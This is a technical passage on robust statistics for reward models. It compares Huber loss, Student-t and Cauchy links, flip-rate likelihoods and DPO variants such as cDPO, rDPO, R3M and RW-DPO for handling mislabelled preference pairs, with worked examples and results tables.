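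Even the global optimum of a t loss can be wrong when an observation has unusual features. In the earlier example of a line fitted to twenty good observations, one bad observation at x = 10 reduced the Huber slope from 1 to 0.30. A t model with ν = 4 and the same noise scale gives 0.75. With the bad observation at x = 100, however, the t loss has minima at slopes of 0.71 and 0.002, and the likelihood is higher at 0.002, where the line passes close to the bad point. *Bayesian Analysis on Limiting the Student-t Linear Regression Model* (2020) explains that an observation far out in the x-direction need not conflict with the others, in which case heavy tails don't reduce its influence.

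### Partial and whole robustness

Even an outlier with ordinary features does not disappear completely from a t model that estimates its scale. When an observation y is extremely far from the rest, its residual is close to y/s whatever the coefficients are, and its density is approximately

constant · s^ν / |y|^(ν+1)

The coefficients have dropped out, but the factor s^ν remains and favours a larger noise scale. Gagnon and Hayashi proved that the posterior distribution approaches one in which each distant outlier contributes exactly this factor, and they call the model partially robust. In their example with 20 observations, one of them infinitely far away, the outlier hardly changed the estimated slope. It raised the slope's posterior standard deviation from 0.038 to 0.045 at ν = 4, and from 0.040 to 0.072 at ν = 10. If a developer fixes s in advance, the factor is constant and has no effect.

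The traces add up. As s grows, each good observation contributes a factor of about 1/s to the likelihood, while each distant outlier contributes s^ν. If there are more than 1/ν times as many outliers as good observations, the outliers win and s grows with them. All the scaled residuals then look small, and the fit behaves like least squares. The share of outliers must therefore stay below

1 / (ν + 1)

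or 20% for ν = 4 and 9% for ν = 10. Gagnon (2025), in *Simple proof of robustness for Bayesian heavy-tailed linear regression models*, checked this limit with 20 observations and ν = 10. The model resisted one outlier, but with three the estimated slope followed them much as it did under normal errors.

In a wholly robust model, an outlier that is far enough away has no effect on the results. This requires heavier tails than any t distribution has. Gagnon's example is the log-Pareto-tailed normal, which matches the normal distribution in the centre and has tails that fall only slightly faster than 1/|r|. It tolerates outliers in up to half the data, but its density has a kink where the centre meets the tails, which can slow the sampling methods used in Bayesian analysis. The t distribution is smooth and keeps the convenient hidden-variance form. Gagnon notes that earlier work found no significant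 difference in robustness between the two distributions in some situations when ν was about 4.

Whole robustness describes what happens as outliers move infinitely far away, and it may give little protection against outliers at moderate distances. Gagnon and Desgagné fitted the wholly robust model and the t model to data on how electric shocks affected the time rats took to cross a box. Outliers noticeably shifted the wholly robust model, while t models with ν around 1 gave much the same line as Tukey's biweight. On a set of insurance claims with 55 observations and 20 parameters, outliers affected the t model most and the biweight least.

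Comparisons with Huber loss have no consistent winner either. Ng and colleagues simulated 210 observations with t noise and estimated ν from the data. The t model was slightly more accurate than Huber regression with 40 or 80 features and less accurate with 120. They also simulated 300 observations with 80 features and normal noise, then changed some responses to 5 or −5. With 10% of the responses changed, the t model was more accurate than Huber regression with a data-driven threshold. With 30% changed, it was less accurate than Huber regression and no better than least squares.

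Moderate outliers matter most for ratings because ratings are bounded. On a ten-point scale with a noise scale of 1.5 points, a rating can be at most six noise scales from a prediction within the range. At that distance, the pull is 0.75 under a t model with ν = 4 and 1.345 under Huber loss, so even the worst possible typo keeps more than half the pull it would have under Huber loss.

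## The case for modelling wrong labels directly

Huber loss and t errors both treat a bad observation as a number too far from its prediction. But a preference label has only two possible values, so a wrong label is the opposite of the right one. A third approach therefore includes label flips in the probability model. In the simplest version, every label flips with the same probability. The most flexible versions give each comparison its own error term, which requires much stronger assumptions.

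### One flip rate for all labels

If labels flip at random with probability ε, a label with margin m has, as explained earlier, the probability

q(m) = ε + (1 − 2ε)σ(m)

and its loss is −log q(m). As m falls towards minus infinity, this loss levels off at −log ε, which is 3.0 for a flip rate of 5%, while the Bradley-Terry loss keeps growing. The pull on the margin is

(1 − 2ε)σ(m)σ(−m) / q(m)

For a strongly contradicted label σ(m) is close to e^m, so the pull is roughly (1 − 2ε)e^m/ε and vanishes exponentially. It peaks at

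m = −½ log((1 − ε)/ε)

With a flip rate ε of 5%, the gradient's magnitude peaks at 0.63, at a margin of −1.47. The method is redescending, like a t model for ratings, but because it assumes some labels are flipped, not because it assumes heavy tails.

Bayes' rule gives the probability that a label is correct, given its margin:

w = (1 − ε)σ(m) / q(m)

The pull is then w − σ(m). With 5% flips, w is 49% at a margin of −3 and 4.5% at −6. Because w has the same role as the expected precision in the t model, the EM algorithm works here too. Each round computes w for every pair, then trains on the recorded label with weight w and on the opposite label with weight 1 − w.

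This model is older than reward models for chatbots. Christiano, Leike and colleagues assumed in *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017) that a person answers at random 10% of the time. Random answers split evenly between the two options, so their formula is the one above with ε = 5%.

Two later methods for DPO use the same parameter differently. Conservative DPO (cDPO), which Eric Mitchell proposed in 2023, is a form of label smoothing. With ℓ for the Bradley-Terry loss, it minimises

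(1 − ε)ℓ(m) + εℓ(−m)

Robust DPO (rDPO), by Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), subtracts the second term instead:

[(1 − ε)ℓ(m) − εℓ(−m)] / (1 − 2ε)

If labels flip at random with probability ε, the rDPO loss averaged over the flips equals the ordinary loss on the unflipped label. *When Human Preferences Flip* gives the pull as σ(−m) − ε for cDPO and σ(−m) + ε/(1 − 2ε) for rDPO. The pulls of the four losses at ε = 5% are as follows.

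| Margin | Bradley-Terry | cDPO | rDPO | Flip likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.05 | −0.003 | 0.10 | 0.04 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.56 | 0.45 |
| −1 | 0.73 | 0.68 | 0.79 | 0.61 |
| −3 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 1.01 | 0.44 |
| −6 | 1.00 | 0.95 | 1.05 | 0.04 |

Of the three losses, only the flip likelihood has a pull that falls toward zero when the model strongly contradicts a label. cDPO mainly stops margins from growing past 2.94, where its pull turns negative. rDPO gives each flipped label slightly more pull than the ordinary loss does and relies on correct labels to cancel the effect of the flipped ones on average. Its loss also has no lower limit, so it keeps pushing up the margins of labels the model already predicts.

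All three corrections need a value for ε, and setting it too low or too high does damage. If 20% of labels flip on pairs where any careful person would choose the same response, the Bradley-Terry loss settles at a margin of 1.4. A flip likelihood with ε set to 5% settles at 1.6, which is hardly better. If 5% of labels flip but the developer assumes 20%, the model can predict at most 80% agreement on any pair. Training then pushes up the margin without limit for every pair with more than 80% agreement, including some with a true margin of only 1.7.

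A developer can estimate the flip rate ε along with the reward model, but only clear pairs provide information about it, because the labels of near-ties split about evenly at any flip rate. Estimating ε therefore requires identifying the clear pairs, and the reward model has to learn to do this from the same labels.

### A shift for each observation

A single flip rate can't say which labels are wrong. Statisticians working on ordinary regression tried to find out by giving each observation its own error term, and this turned out to have a close connection with Huber loss. Write each observed rating as a prediction plus a shift γᵢ plus normal noise. With a free shift for every rating, any model would fit perfectly, so the method charges for each shift in proportion to its size (an L1 penalty). With rᵢ for the residual in noise scales, it minimises

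½ Σ (rᵢ − γᵢ)² + λ Σ |γᵢ|

For a residual between −λ and λ, the best shift is zero and the cost is r²/2. For a larger one, the best shift absorbs everything beyond λ. The cost is then λ²/2 for the part that remains and λ(|r| − λ) for the shift, which add up to

λ|r| − λ²/2

This is Huber loss with k = λ. *Challenges of cellwise outliers* (2023) traces the connection to Sardy and colleagues (2001), while She and Owen (2010), in *Outlier Detection Using Nonconvex Penalized Regression*, credit Gannaz (2006) and Antoniadis (2007). She and Owen also show that the connection holds when we estimate the noise scale with Huber's convex criterion.

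In the earlier example of nine ratings, the typo of 10 lies 6.97 points above the Huber estimate. The shift absorbs 4.75 of those points and leaves 2.22, which is exactly the threshold. This remainder is the constant pull that critics of Huber loss object to.

She and Owen extend the connection to other penalties with the rule that the shift and the pull add up to the residual. If the penalty stops growing for large shifts, a shift can absorb a large residual entirely and leave no pull. Such a penalty is not convex, and it gives a redescending method. Hard thresholding, the extreme case, gives small residuals no shift and absorbs large ones entirely, which amounts to deleting the observations with large residuals.

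She and Owen tested both versions on an artificial dataset of 75 observations that statisticians use as a hard case. It has ten outliers and four sound observations with unusual features. The L1 version flagged the four sound observations and none of the ten outliers, and no choice of λ fixed this. Hard thresholding flagged exactly the ten outliers. In a larger simulation, 200 of 1,000 observations were outliers with high leverage. Hard thresholding missed 0.4% of them, while the MM-estimator, a standard robust regression method, missed 57%. However, hard thresholding had a good starting point because She and Owen first ran another robust regression.

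### Shifts in a reward model

Bukharin, Hong and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback*, apply the L1 version to preference pairs and call it R3M. A shift δ raises the margin of a pair, at a price of λ per unit:

−log σ(m + δ) + λ|δ|

The best shift for a given margin is

δ = max(log(1/λ − 1) − m, 0)

If a pair's margin is above the cut-off log(1/λ − 1), the pair trains as usual. If the margin is below the cut-off, the shift raises it to the cut-off, where the label's pull is exactly λ. R3M therefore caps the pull of a label, as Huber loss does for a rating, but never reduces it to zero.

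The cap has limited use here because the Bradley-Terry pull never exceeds 1 even without it. For the shifts to affect only labels that the model contradicts, the cut-off must be zero or lower, so λ must be at least 0.5. A flipped label then keeps at least half of its maximum pull. A smaller λ lowers the cap but also shifts some pairs whose labels the model predicts correctly.

Bukharin and colleagues prove a bound on the squared error of the estimated rewards. With n pairs, s wrong labels and p separate rewards to estimate, it is of order

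(s + p) / n

The bound shrinks to zero only if the number of wrong labels grows more slowly than the dataset, which rules out a steady flip rate of 5%. The theorem also gives less support for shifts than it appears to. It sets the penalty to 1/n in an objective that averages the log-likelihood over n pairs, which corresponds to λ = 1 in the formula above. The cut-off is then minus infinity and every shift is zero, so the bound holds equally for the ordinary loss under the same limits on the rewards.

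The experiments are better evidence. On three simulated robots, with three kinds of label noise at three levels each, R3M beat the ordinary loss in 26 of the 27 settings. For a four-legged robot with moderately random labels, the controller trained with R3M reached 85% of the return it would get with the true reward, compared with 67% for the ordinary loss. Both methods did poorly when the researchers flipped the labels on the quarter of pairs with the clearest winners. Returns fell to 8–21% of the true-reward level with the ordinary loss and 16–26% with R3M.

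In the language experiments, they added shifts to DPO and trained Llama 2 7B on HH-RLHF and on OpenAI's summarization data, without flipping any extra labels. Claude 3 compared the resulting models' outputs with the starting model's. With the shifts, the win rate rose from 59.9% to 64.1% for dialogue and from 57.7% to 62.1% for summaries. These gains are suggestive at best, because with 800 test prompts each rate has a standard error of about 1.7 points. For summaries, dropping suspicious pairs and retraining reached 62.6% but required twice as much training.

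### Weights that can reverse a label

*Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization*, a paper from October 2026, replaces the shift with a reliability weight w between 0 and 1 for each comparison. Its method, RW-DPO, gives the recorded label the probability

wσ(m) + (1 − w)σ(−m)

A weight of 1 gives ordinary DPO. With a weight of ½ the label has no effect, and with a weight of 0 the model trains on the opposite label. If all comparisons share the weight 1 − ε, the result is the flip likelihood again.

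Free weights would explain away every surprise, so RW-DPO charges for distrust. With u = −log w, the charge is the minimax-concave penalty,

λu − u²/(2a) if u ≤ aλ

aλ²/2 if u > aλ

Its initial slope λ keeps w at exactly 1 for most labels, as an L1 penalty would. The flat part makes a full reversal affordable, because distrust costs nothing extra once w has fallen below e^(−aλ). The algorithm runs as follows:

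1. Train with ordinary DPO and set every weight to 1.
2. Divide each label's margin by the same robust scale as for Huber loss, computed here from all the margins, to get z.
3. Keep w = 1 for every label with z ≥ 0. For the others, let g = tanh(|z|/2), let v be the slope of the penalty at the current weight, and set w = min(1, v(1 + g) / (2g(1 + v))).
4. Retrain with the new weights. A comparison with w below ½ now pushes the model in the opposite direction.
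5. Return to step 2.

On the first pass, step 3 lowers only the weights of labels with z below −c, where c = log(1 + λ). A lower weight makes the penalty flatter, so the weight can fall further on the next pass. With c = 1 and a penalty that goes flat at a weight of 0.3, a label whose margin stays at z = −1.5 settles at a weight of 0.71. If the margin stays at z = −3, the weight falls to 0.67, 0.56 and 0.50 in the first three passes and reaches zero in the seventh.

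### What one label can reveal

However good the algorithm, a single label contains limited evidence about whether it is a flip. Suppose the true margin d is known and a flip is as likely as not. The best rule is to call the label a flip whenever it names the response with the lower true score. This rule fails exactly when the person's own choice went against the margin, and *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* gives the probability of that as

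1 / (1 + e^|d|)

The error is 26.9% at d = 1 and 4.7% at d = 3. Identifying every flip in a dataset of n comparisons requires margins of about log n, or 11.5 for 100,000 comparisons. At that margin, the Bradley-Terry model predicts one surprising choice in 100,000.

Fewer than half of real labels are flipped, so it takes stronger evidence to conclude that a particular label was. If 5% of labels are flipped, a label that contradicts a true margin of 1 has only a 12.5% chance of being flipped. The chance rises to 51% at a margin of 3 and 96% at a margin of 6. An algorithm that reverses every label that contradicts a small margin will therefore mostly reverse labels that were not flipped.

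Unlike R3M, RW-DPO has a guarantee for data in which a fixed share of labels is wrong. In a linear model, it recovers the direction of the true parameters and identifies nearly all of the flipped labels. But the guarantee requires the typical margin to grow faster than log n as the dataset grows, and collecting more labels does not make annotators more decisive. The first DPO fit must also point in the right direction. Random flips usually allow this because they shrink a linear model's margins without changing its direction much. Flips that depend on a feature of the responses can change the direction of the first fit, and RW-DPO then stays near the wrong answer.

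In simulations with labels flipped at random at rates of 10% to 40%, the relative error in the parameters was 0.632 for ordinary DPO and 0.381 for RW-DPO. A likelihood with a single flip rate, which John Copas proposed in 1988, reached 0.385, so RW-DPO's separate weights added almost nothing. Most of the gain came from restoring the size of the parameters. Their direction, which determines how a linear reward model ranks responses, barely improved. The angle between the estimated and true parameters was 0.383 for DPO and 0.378 for RW-DPO, compared with 0.150 for a fit to the correct labels.

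Separate weights were more useful when flips occurred only on clear pairs. RW-DPO flagged 95% of the flips and 0.8% of the sound labels. An L1 shift like R3M's flagged 99% of the flips but also 34.5% of the sound labels. But trimming, which just discards the worst-fitting comparisons, flagged 94% and 0.4%. RW-DPO also does little harm when the data are clean. With no flips, its error was 0.178, against 0.162 for DPO and 0.311 for the single-rate likelihood. The researchers tuned every method on clean validation labels, which developers often don't have.

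They also flipped some of the labels at random in 19,852 UltraFeedback comparisons and fine-tuned a language model with 1.5 billion parameters on them. They used a separate reward model to compare the responses with those of a model trained with DPO on unflipped labels. They set the flip rate in cDPO and rDPO to its true value. PLC-DPO, another method from 2026, mixes each label with its opposite in proportions that depend on the margin.

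| Win rate (%) | No added flips | 10% | 20% | 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 50.0 | 45.9 | 41.7 | 34.5 |
| cDPO | – | 43.9 | 36.6 | 29.9 |
| rDPO | – | 49.4 | 46.6 | 40.0 |
| PLC-DPO | 53.8 | 53.7 | 54.2 | 54.0 |
| RW-DPO | 52.8 | 53.4 | 53.7 | 55.1 |

RW-DPO's win rate held steady as flips increased, but probably not because it identified the flipped labels. It flagged only 30 to 31% of them, along with 11 to 13% of the unflipped labels. PLC-DPO won just as often even though it spread its corrections evenly over flipped and unflipped labels. Both methods also beat DPO when there were no added flips, so part of the benefit may come from weakening the training signal on any label that conflicts with the model's prediction. The guarantee doesn't cover the settings in this experiment either, because they lower the weights of suspicious labels without reversing them. The comparison left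 out the single-rate likelihood, so the simulation remains the only test of whether separate weights improve on it.

### Reliability by annotator or by pair

Many labels from one person are better evidence about that person than one label is about a pair. *RE-PO* (Cao, Xu and colleagues, 2025) gives each annotator a probability of recording the right label. It runs the EM procedure described above and, after each round, sets this probability to the average w of the annotator's labels. On MultiPref, a dataset with 227 annotators, this raised Llama 3 8B's length-controlled win rate on the AlpacaEval 2 benchmark from 36.7% to 41.1%. The paper does not compare this with using a single flip rate for everyone, so the gain may not come from estimating each annotator's reliability separately.

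Their main experiments test the single-rate model. The UltraFeedback data had no annotator identities, so they treated all labels as the work of one annotator and estimated one flip rate. Length-corrected win rates rose from 28.5% to 35.5% for Mistral 7B and from 40.8% to 44.1% for Llama 3 8B. On Llama, label smoothing reached 41.3%, rDPO 37.3% and Hölder-DPO, which uses a redescending loss, 39.3%. The Mistral gain depended on the starting value and update speed. The main comparison used the best setting, and others gave 30.1% to 33.4%. This is still the most direct evidence that the flip likelihood works on a language model, and it somewhat weakens the objection that nobody knows ε.

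An annotator can also be consistently wrong, for example after misreading which end of a scale is good. *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip* (Hosseini, Abdolali and colleagues, 2026) multiplies the margin m by a trust value α for each annotator, so the label has probability σ(αm). A negative α reverses that person's labels. A flip rate sets a minimum probability of error, but a positive α does not, so an occasional misclick on a very clear pair remains almost impossible under the model.

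Reversing every trust value and every reward leaves all the probabilities unchanged, so the data alone cannot show which annotators are reliable. Hosseini and colleagues start training with all rewards equal and all annotators trusted, so the majority determines which of the two solutions the method learns. The method learned the rewards the right way round in all 200 simulated runs with three reliable annotators and one who tended to prefer the worse option, but never did with one reliable annotator and three contrary ones. A single flip rate has the same ambiguity between ε and 1 − ε, and developers resolve it by assuming that most labels are right.

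The other objection to a constant ε is that some pairs are harder to judge than others. *When Human Preferences Flip* makes the flip rate a logistic function of the responses' lengths, the predictability of their text and the gap between their rewards. In tests with added flips, the researchers let the estimated rate depend on the lengths alone. With 40% of UltraFeedback labels flipped, a one-billion-parameter model trained this way agreed with 70.8% of clean test labels, against 51.9% for DPO and 54.1% for the best alternative. However, they had scored the pairs with a logistic model of all three features and flipped every pair above a cut-off. A method can undo many of these flips by learning even part of that rule, but random misclicks follow no rule it could learn.

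The proofs behind these models share a circular assumption. Cao and colleagues show that their procedure recovers each annotator's reliability if the reward model already matches the true preferences. *When Human Preferences Flip* proves that training recovers the true preferences if the flip rates are right, and that the flip rates converge if the preferences are right. In practice, a model has to learn both together from the same labels. If annotators favour long answers, a model whose flip rates depend on length can treat those labels as errors or as evidence that longer answers are better, and the labels alone may fit either explanation.

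## What the two methods become when a label only names a winner

Huber loss and the Student-t model both start from a residual, but a preference label only records which response won, so there is no number to compare with the margin m. A better way to adapt each method is to start from the noise it assumes and work out what that noise implies for a label. Coding the label as 1 and subtracting the predicted probability σ(m) is quicker, but that residual can never exceed 1, so Huber loss with a threshold of 1.345 would never reach its linear part.

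### From noise to loss

In Thurstone's account of two noisy impressions, a label with margin m has probability F(m), where F is the distribution function of the noise in the difference between the impressions. If this noise is symmetric and has density f, maximum likelihood minimises

loss(m) = −log F(m)

and the upward pull on the margin is

f(m) / F(m)

Normal noise gives the probit loss, −log Φ(m). When the margin m is strongly negative, the size of the gradient is close to |m| + 1/|m|, so it grows without limit, as in least squares.

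*Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) derives the Bradley-Terry loss from logistic noise with a scale of 1. The gradient of this loss with respect to the reward margin m has magnitude σ(−m), which levels off at 1 as m becomes more negative.

Huber loss corresponds to noise that is normal in the middle and has exponential tails beyond k. In the lower tail of this distribution, F(m) equals f(m)/k, so when Huber's method is applied to preference pairs, a label with a margin below −k has a pull of exactly k. The standard Bradley-Terry loss behaves in almost the same way because its logistic distribution also has exponential tails. A developer who trains with it already has the kind of protection that Huber loss offers for ratings.

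Student-t noise gives the loss −log F_ν(m), where F_ν is the distribution function of the t distribution with ν degrees of freedom. The probability F_ν(−x) shrinks like x^(−ν) for large x, so the pull of a strongly contradicted label falls like

ν / |m|

The scale of the noise doesn't affect this limit. With ν = 1 the noise is Cauchy and the probability has a simple formula:

F₁(m) = 1/2 + arctan(m)/π

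Statisticians have used this model for yes-or-no data under several names. Chuanhai Liu called it robit regression in 2004. Koenker and Yoon, in *Parametric Links for Binary Choice Models*, call F_ν the Gosset link, after the statistician who published as "Student". *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes training a reward model as logistic regression on reward differences, so the statisticians' results carry over to reward models. The difference between two t-distributed errors does not itself follow a t distribution, except when ν = 1, so these models assume t noise for the difference and not for each impression.

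The t family comes very close to Bradley-Terry when ν is about 7 (Lewandowski, Liu and Vander Wiel, 2010, *Parameter Expansion and Efficient Inference*). Scaling the t distribution with ν = 7 by a factor of 1.53 gives it the same standard deviation as the logistic distribution. The chance that a label contradicts a margin of 3 is then 4.6%, against 4.7% for Bradley-Terry. At a margin of 6, the chances are 0.29% and 0.25%. They differ clearly only at margins around 10, where they are 0.016% and 0.0045%.

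The table shows the pull of a contradicted label under each loss, including the Bradley-Terry model with a constant flip rate of 10%.

| Margin | Probit | Bradley-Terry | t link, ν = 7 | Cauchy link | Bradley-Terry with 10% flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 1.53 | 0.73 | 0.74 | 0.64 | 0.50 |
| −3 | 3.28 | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.31 | 0.26 |
| −10 | 10.10 | 1.00 | 0.61 | 0.10 | 0.0004 |

Hamilton and colleagues noted that the normal (probit) and logistic versions usually give very similar fits. Relying on that similarity is risky when labels are flipped, because a flipped label at a margin of −10 produces a gradient ten times as large under the probit loss as under the logistic loss. The Cauchy link and the flip likelihood produce similar gradients at a margin of −3, but at −10 the Cauchy gradient is more than 250 times as large.

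A t link protects against flipped labels noticeably better than Bradley-Terry only if ν is well below 7. *Permuted and Augmented Stick-Breaking Bayesian Multinomial Regression* (Zhang and Zhou, 2016) also uses 7 as the value below which robit regression penalises badly misclassified observations less than logistic regression does. With ν = 7, the pull peaks at 0.96 just beyond a margin of −3, then fades slowly. With the Cauchy link (ν = 1), it peaks at 0.72 at a margin of only −0.43. As with ratings, a fading pull makes the loss non-convex, so no t link gives a loss that is convex in the margin, as the probit and Bradley-Terry losses are.

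### What a t model infers from a contradicted label

The hidden-variance story told for ratings works for labels too, with a separate precision u for each comparison. The label shows only the sign of the difference, so the EM algorithm has to fill in both the precision and the difference. From the formulas that Lewandowski and colleagues give, the expected precision for a pair with margin m is

w = F_{ν+2}(m√(1 + 2/ν)) / F_ν(m)

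and the residual that stands in for the missing number is

r̂ = f_ν(m) / F_{ν+2}(m√(1 + 2/ν))

Their product is f_ν(m)/F_ν(m), the pull. In a linear reward model the algorithm runs as follows:

1. Start from a rough fit, or with all parameters at zero, and compute the margin of every pair.
2. Compute w and r̂ for each pair.
3. Refit by weighted least squares, as if each pair had come with an observed score difference of m + r̂ and a weight of w.
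4. Return to step 2 until the estimates settle.

Suppose the label contradicts a margin of −10. Normal noise implies that the person's impression barely favoured the winner, so the algorithm fills in a difference of 0.1. The residual is 10.1 and the weight is 1, so the pull is 10.1. With Cauchy noise, the algorithm fills in a difference of about 5, which raises the residual to about 15. A residual that large suggests a very noisy comparison, so the weight is only 0.0066 and the pull is 0.10.

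Lewandowski and colleagues warn that plain EM can be slow here. They speed it up by also estimating the scales of the hidden variables at each step, then converting the result back to the original model. A neural reward model doesn't need EM, because gradient descent can minimize −log F_ν(m) directly.

The constant flip rate follows from the same model with a different distribution for u. As in the model of random answers by Christiano, Leike and colleagues, a share 2ε of labels are coin tosses, here with a precision of zero, and the rest follow Bradley-Terry. The t link therefore suits annotators whose attention varies by degrees, while the flip likelihood suits those who usually pay attention but sometimes don't look at all. A low precision doesn't make the wrong label more likely than the right one in either model, so neither describes a person who has misread the instructions and reverses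 every choice.

### A different model with a similar name

t-logistic regression is easy to confuse with robit regression. Hayashi and Eguchi (2025), in *On a class of binary regression models and their robust estimation*, describe both as using the t distribution as a link function, but the formulas differ. Ding and Vishwanathan (2010), in *t-logistic regression*, don't start from noise in an impression. They replace the exponential function in the logistic model with the t-exponential, which comes from statistical physics:

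exp_t(u) = (1 + (1 − t)u)^(1/(1 − t))

For a preference pair, the recorded label then has probability

exp_t(m/2 − G)

where G depends on m and makes the probabilities of the two possible labels add up to 1. Here t is a parameter between 1 and 2, not a number of degrees of freedom. As t approaches 1, the model becomes Bradley-Terry.

The t-logistic and t-link models behave alike for strongly contradicted labels. The t-logistic pull falls like 1/((t − 1)|m|), so t = 1.6 matches a t link with ν of about 1.7 in the far tail. At margins of −1, −3 and −10, the t-logistic pull is 0.39, 0.32 and 0.14. The t-logistic loss is not convex, and it grows only logarithmically as the margin falls. Ding and Vishwanathan report that their algorithm tolerated label noise and depended little on its starting values, although sensitivity to starting values is the usual worry with a non-convex loss.

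### One flipped pair with unusual features

Capping the pull leaves leverage untouched, but a pull that fades can offset it. In a linear reward model, take a flipped pair with a clear winner and multiply its features x by a growing factor c. Its margin becomes more negative in proportion, so what matters is how fast the pull falls compared with how fast the features grow:

- Under Bradley-Terry the pull stays near 1, so the influence grows in proportion to c, without limit.
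- Under the Cauchy link the pull falls like 1/c, so the influence levels off.
- Under the flip likelihood the pull falls exponentially in c, so the influence vanishes.

This example shows how much one flipped label can affect a reward model with a single feature. The responses in each of 100 ordinary pairs differ by 1 in that feature, and the response with more of it wins 88 times. We then add one flipped pair in which the difference is 10 or 100. The table gives the fitted probability that the response with more of the feature wins an ordinary pair.

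| Loss | No flipped pair | Flipped pair with a difference of 10 | Flipped pair with a difference of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry | 88% | 78% | 50% |
| Cauchy link | 88% | 87% | 87% |
| Bradley-Terry with 10% flips | 88% | 88% | 88% |

A single label erases what the Bradley-Terry model had learned from the other hundred labels. The loss caps each label's gradient with respect to the reward difference, but the cap doesn't help here because the features multiply that gradient by 100.

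Hayashi and Eguchi prove a general version of this result. They measure an outlier's effect as its margin times its pull, and show that this product is unbounded if the noise density falls at least exponentially fast, as it does for the normal and logistic distributions. For Cauchy noise, the product stays bounded.

Bounded influence still leaves a trace, as Momozaki and Nakagawa (2023), in *Robustness of Bayesian ordinal response model against outliers via divergence approach*, show for responses in ordered categories. They ask whether the posterior distribution approaches the one without the outlier as the outlier becomes more extreme. Their theorem says that it doesn't, whatever the link function, and they point out that this includes the t and Cauchy links. A preference pair with a t link shows why. If θ stands for the parameters, a flipped pair with features cx multiplies the posterior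 by approximately

constant · c^(−ν) · |xᵀθ|^(−ν)

The factor c^(−ν) is the same for all parameter values, so it drops out. The last factor remains, and it favours parameters that give this pair a smaller margin. In the t model for ratings, an outlier similarly leaves a factor that depends on the noise scale. Under the flip likelihood, the pair's factor approaches the constant ε, so the outlier stops affecting the fit. This does not contradict the theorem, because the flip likelihood's coin tosses amount to infinitely large noise, which no proper distribution has.

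Momozaki and Nakagawa also simulated data with four ordered categories and a single feature, and measured how much each observation changed the posterior. With a probit link, observations that contradicted the model had a large effect. With a Cauchy link, the effect was small but didn't reach zero. The effect approached zero when they kept the probit link but replaced the log-likelihood with a robust divergence, a measure of fit under which a very improbable observation contributes almost the same amount whatever the parameters are. Hayashi and Eguchi show that, in one special case, such a divergence is equivalent to squared error on the predicted probability. So the quick fix of coding the label as 1 does redescend. This happens because the logistic curve is flat at its ends, not because of Huber loss.

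None of these losses controls leverage in general. The comparisons above all assume that the model already gives the flipped pair a clear margin in the other direction. If the pair has large features of a type that no other pair has, its margin starts near zero. At zero margin, the pull is 0.5 for Bradley-Terry, 0.64 for the Cauchy link and 0.4 for the likelihood with 10% flips, so the pair's influence grows with the size of its features under all three. For example, if the only pair with a long block of code has a flipped label, the model will learn the wrong preference about code with any of these losses.

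### Journals, journeys and mislabelled digits

Ali and Aslam (2020), in *Paired Comparisons Modeling using t-Distribution with Bayesian Analysis*, fitted the t link to real paired comparisons. Their data are 3,727 citations between four statistics journals from 1987 to 1989, each counted as a win for the journal cited. The probability that journal i beats journal j is F_ν(θᵢ − θⱼ), where θ is a journal's score. They tried six values of ν from 1 to 30, each with two priors, and got the same ranking every time: the *Journal of the Royal Statistical Society, Series B*, then *Biometrika*, the *Journal of the American Statistical Association* and *Communications in Statistics*.

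With a uniform prior, the score gap between the top and bottom journals fell from 5.60 at ν = 1 to 1.89 at ν = 30. The fitted probability that the top journal beats the bottom one changed much less, from 94.4% to 96.6%, and the observed share was 94.2%. The chi-square statistic, which measures the mismatch between fitted and observed counts, was as follows:

| ν | Chi-square | p-value |
|---|---|---|
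| 1 | 7.51 | 0.06 |
| 2 | 4.66 | 0.20 |
| 3 | 3.76 | 0.29 |
| 4 | 4.10 | 0.25 |
| 15 | 6.65 | 0.08 |
| 30 | 6.69 | 0.08 |

The best fit is at ν = 3, but a conventional 5% test rejects none of the six models. Fitting the Bradley-Terry model to the same counts gives a chi-square of 4.65, about the same as at ν = 2. The data therefore give no strong reason to replace Bradley-Terry. They also don't test how flips affect the t link, since Ali and Aslam added no errors and citation counts have few obvious ones.

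Choices between ways of travelling gave clearer evidence of heavy tails. *Robust discrete choice models with t-distributed kernel errors* (Krueger, Bierlaire and colleagues, 2021) covers trips in London on which people walked, cycled, drove or took public transport. The researchers trained on 9,658 trips by 4,000 people and tested on one trip each by another 1,000. The t model had one more parameter than the probit model and raised the log-likelihood from −8,295.6 to −8,099.7 on the training data. On the test data, the log-likelihood rose from −962.0 to −955.6, so the typical probability given to the actual choice rose by about 0.6%. The estimate of ν was 2.23, with a 95% interval from 1.77 to 2.72.

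This is good evidence against normal noise in choices, but the case for replacing Bradley-Terry with a t link is weaker. Krueger and colleagues compared the t model only with probit, in which a single surprising choice can influence the fit without limit, and a logistic model might have come closer to the t model. The heavy tails may not come from recording errors. When the researchers let ν differ between options, it was 18.5 for public transport compared with driving, 4.7 for walking and 1.2 for cycling. People cycled on only 3.5% of trips, and the model included their age, sex and number of cars but not whether they were keen cyclists, so a committed cyclist's ordinary commute would appear as an outlier.

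Tests with deliberately wrong labels are more relevant to flips. *Two-temperature logistic regression based on the Tsallis divergence* (2017) compares t-logistic with ordinary logistic regression on six classification datasets with 10% label noise. The t-logistic version was more accurate on five, mostly by small margins. Accuracy rose from 93.8% to 95.4% on the dataset with the largest gain and from 87.1% to 87.6% on the handwritten digits of MNIST. On the sixth dataset, which contains DNA sequences, accuracy fell from 84.7% to 83.8%.

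Claims that robit itself is robust to flipped labels rest more on theory. *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Sparse Softmax Regression* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes robit as more robust to flipped labels than the logistic and probit models. It also proves an error bound for fitting robit across many machines, some of which send false results. The paper's experiments use only the softmax model, which extends logistic regression to several classes, so they don't test whether robit is more robust.

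### Why labels say little about ν

With ratings, a few residuals at ten times the noise scale are direct evidence of heavy tails. A label doesn't show how large the noise was, so we can infer ν only from how often labels contradict clear margins, and that rate is tiny under most values of ν. At a margin of 6, it is 0.25% under Bradley-Terry and 0.29% under the t link with ν = 7. We would need about 55,000 labels, all on pairs known to have that margin, for the difference to reach two standard errors.

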